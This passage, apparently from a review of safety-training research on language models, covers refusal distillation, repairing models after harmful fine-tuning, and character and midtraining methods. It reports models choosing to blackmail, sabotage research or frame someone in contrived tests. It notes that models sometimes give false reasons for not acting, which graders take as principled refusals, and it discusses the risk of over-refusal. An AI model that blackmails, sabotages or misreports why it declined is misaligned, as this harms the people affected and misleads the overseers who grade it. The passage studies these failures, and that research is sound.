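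ThinkSafe strengthens a disposition that the model already has. Lee and colleagues warn that it may not work for a base model without earlier safety training, because such a model would have no refusals to bring out.

### Teachers for refusal only

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) make a teacher that refuses everything. They find a chat model's refusal direction much as König and colleagues did, but add it to the activations of a copy of the model instead of steering against it. The copy is the teacher, and the original model is the student.

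Most of the information in the teacher's probabilities is unrelated to refusing, so the method, published in June 2026, first finds the part that is related. The teacher refuses a set of harmless requests. At every position in these refusals, Li and colleagues list the tokens whose probability rose most compared with the original model, then keep the 50 tokens that appear on the most lists. The student then writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for only those 50 tokens.

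Across seven safety benchmarks, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9 to 0.9 percent in Qwen3-4B. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.3 to 4.1 percent and from 3.8 to 3.5 percent, perhaps because their learning rate was one tenth as high. Average capability scores changed by less than one point in all four models.

Such a teacher could make its students refuse harmless requests, and none of the twelve benchmarks measures this over-refusal directly. Scores for following ordinary instructions fell by only 1 to 2 points, so the students did not start refusing everything, but that test contains few harmless requests that look dangerous. Because the teacher does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, the student's ability to do so has to come from the choice of training prompts and from its earlier training.

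In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (July 2026), Guo, Ma and colleagues designed a method for repairing a model after an attack, using one teacher for harmful prompts and another for everything else. They first compromised chat models by fine-tuning them on a useful skill, such as writing database queries, together with 1,500 harmful examples. The compromised models had the skill but answered about 60 percent of harmful requests. In the repair, the student learns to match the original model's token probabilities on harmful prompts and the compromised model's on task prompts.

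This worked well when Guo and colleagues repaired and tested the models in their usual chat format. After an attack in a plain format, the repaired Llama 2 answered 2.1 percent of harmful requests (1.7 percent for the original model), Qwen2.5 answered 6.6 percent (originally 9.3) and Gemma 2 answered 5.6 percent (originally 2.4). Accuracy on database queries changed by about one point at most.

A repair in the plain format was less successful after an attack in the chat format. The repaired Llama 2 answered 28.3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 18.6 percent for the original model in the plain format, and its accuracy on queries fell from 61 to 57 percent. Other repair methods often did far worse when the formats differed, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch can affect theirs too. The choice of teacher also depends on a label for each training prompt, so someone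 has to know which prompts are harmful.

All three methods were tested mostly on single harmful requests, some from the same collections as the training data. Such tests show whether a refusal carries over to new examples of a known kind of situation, but little about how a model acts when values conflict in a situation nobody has written down.

### Examples of behavior and reasons for it

A developer can't list every such conflict but can write down principles for resolving them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers described in December 2024, was an early attempt to train a model on reasoning about written principles. The model received a safety policy with each prompt and wrote reasoning that applied the policy to the request. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it had to recall the policy itself.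 They then used reinforcement learning to train the model further.

The best comparison between examples and reasons is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three contrived scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, then fine-tuned it on different kinds of model-written data.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
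|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant behaved well in every example in the second and third rows. To get the better version, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model instructions about ethics while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instructions before training. These responses explained why the assistant rejected the harmful option, while the earlier ones often just ignored that option.

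The last row is more relevant to edge cases. In the advice data, a user describes a dilemma in a chat and the assistant answers, whereas in the test the assistant faces its own dilemma and acts through software tools. A model that had only learned to recognize familiar scenarios would not have improved.

The quality of the advice data mattered at least as much as its subject. In the final step of making the data, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values that Claude should have, and rewrote the response to fit better. A model trained on data made without this step made harmful choices 19 percent of the time, hardly better than with no training. The rewriting may have changed more than the reasons given in the responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of those reasons.

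Evidence from refusals is mixed on whether including reasoning in the training data helps. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals, the average failure rate on the safety tests rose from 19.1 to 33.7 percent in DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter student but fell slightly in Qwen3-0.6B, from 29.6 to 27.0 percent. Reasoning scores dropped in both models. Indecisive reasoning can also do harm, as in the students that picked up their teacher's hesitation about whether to help with a harmful request.

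### Character as training data

A developer can also try to give the model a whole character, rather than explain single decisions, and hope that it acts accordingly in new situations. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of this approach in *Open Character Training*. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that puts humanity's flourishing first.

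A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the student answered the same prompts in its usual way. The student was trained with DPO to prefer the teacher's answers. It then wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those. The students were small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the first stage passed the character from one model family to others.

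To test how deep the change went, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. The trained models usually stayed in character, and did so more often than models that had only received instructions about the character. In a second test, the untrained model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier then predicted the intended character from the continuation. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for Llama after the first training stage alone and 0.95 after both. For Qwen, it rose from 0.66 to 0.86.

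These tests put models in situations unlike their training, but they mainly measure manner. A model can sound loving and still make a poor decision when two people's interests conflict. Honesty may also have declined. Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of capability except in a deliberately malicious character. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 percent with both the loving and the flourishing character, a drop well outside the margin of error. The Llama and Gemma scores changed by 3 points or less.

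The Google DeepMind researchers tested decisions more directly. They wrote a list of good traits and generated two kinds of data from it. The first was documents, such as blog posts, emails and research papers, about a world in which Gemini has those traits. The second was chats in which Gemini shows the traits while answering a single difficult question. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the chat responses with the relevant trait in its instructions. The researchers deleted those instructions before training Gemini 3 Flash.

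They chose four tests that each differed from the chats in some important way:

- The model acts as a therapist, and over many turns a simulated client tries to get it to confirm a delusion.
- The model works with tools under strong pressure to break a rule in order to reach a target.
- The model faces a threat to its goals or its autonomy, as in the blackmail scenario.
- An auditing model spends five turns trying to make it violate a particular trait, changing tactics as it goes.

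Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the chats. Early versions trained on documents could already list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

Agents need especially careful checks because lost ability can look like good behavior. The synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and some models became worse at using tools as a result. A model that can no longer call a tool also can't misuse it, and it sometimes gives a false reason for not acting, which a grader may count as a principled refusal. Google DeepMind reduced this problem by mixing in ordinary training data.

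Anthropic had more success training a model on a large collection of documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI found almost no such benefit in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action, a second on the same number about systems that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

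On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples usually did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, all three had about the same average. The documents explained why each system had rejected the alternative, so including reasons doesn't by itself guarantee wider generalization.

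OpenAI's result may differ from Anthropic's because OpenAI's documents described fictional systems in a narrow set of scenarios rather than the model's own character. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also put a lot of effort into revising their data. OpenAI suggests that other kinds of documents might work better and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Whether only foreseen cases improve

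When targeted data closely resembles the test, it seems to repair mainly the cases someone thought of. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so the training data may not be the only cause.

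Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the objection in a more controlled setting. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading ships according to a seven-clause charter. They trained models first on documents about the whole charter, then on worked examples that required only five of the clauses. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent. In a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, compliance rose only from 26 to 37 percent. Both models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, with or without the documents.

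The documents included examples of AI systems following all seven clauses. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the benefit shrank, so describing a rule is evidently less effective than demonstrating it. This may be an unusually hard case, however, because the charter's clauses are arbitrary conventions, such as giving priority to the crew with the fewest runs that year. A model that understands why it shouldn't blackmail one person can work out that it shouldn't blackmail another, but it couldn't work out a tie-breaking rule that way.

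A second experiment showed that a few examples can determine which of two conflicting values a model follows. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents favoring the charter, then on 8,192 assignments where following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. After they changed 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, to favor saving money over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it endorsed the charter as readily as before.

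The 2 percent is less surprising than it sounds, because the other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well. All the evidence in that stage of training about which motive the model should have came from the 164. Everyday prompts are similarly uninformative about a teacher's values, so a small number of conflicts could do a great deal to pass those values on if they are well chosen, or undo that if they are careless. Baines and colleagues ran most of their settings only once, and they expect leading laboratories to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

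The advice data and Google DeepMind's four tests are the best evidence against the objection. In both cases, training on conversations changed how a model acted in situations of a different kind. Developers therefore have to foresee the trait but not the exact situation. So far, they have also chosen the tests. Anthropic compared many versions of its data by their results on the same scenarios, and Google DeepMind used its auditing test to guide improvements. The models never trained on those tests, but the developers kept the data that gave good results on them, so the results probably overstate how well the same methods would work in situations nobody has considered.

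It is also hard to predict what else training will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time. They measured how the models' choices changed in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. Training on one value often shifted others, but similarity between the written descriptions of two values correlated at only 0.05 with the size of the shift. Similarity between a model's activations as it applied each value correlated at 0.45, still far below the maximum of about 0.89 for a method of this kind. Even training on a good value can have unwelcome side effects. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.
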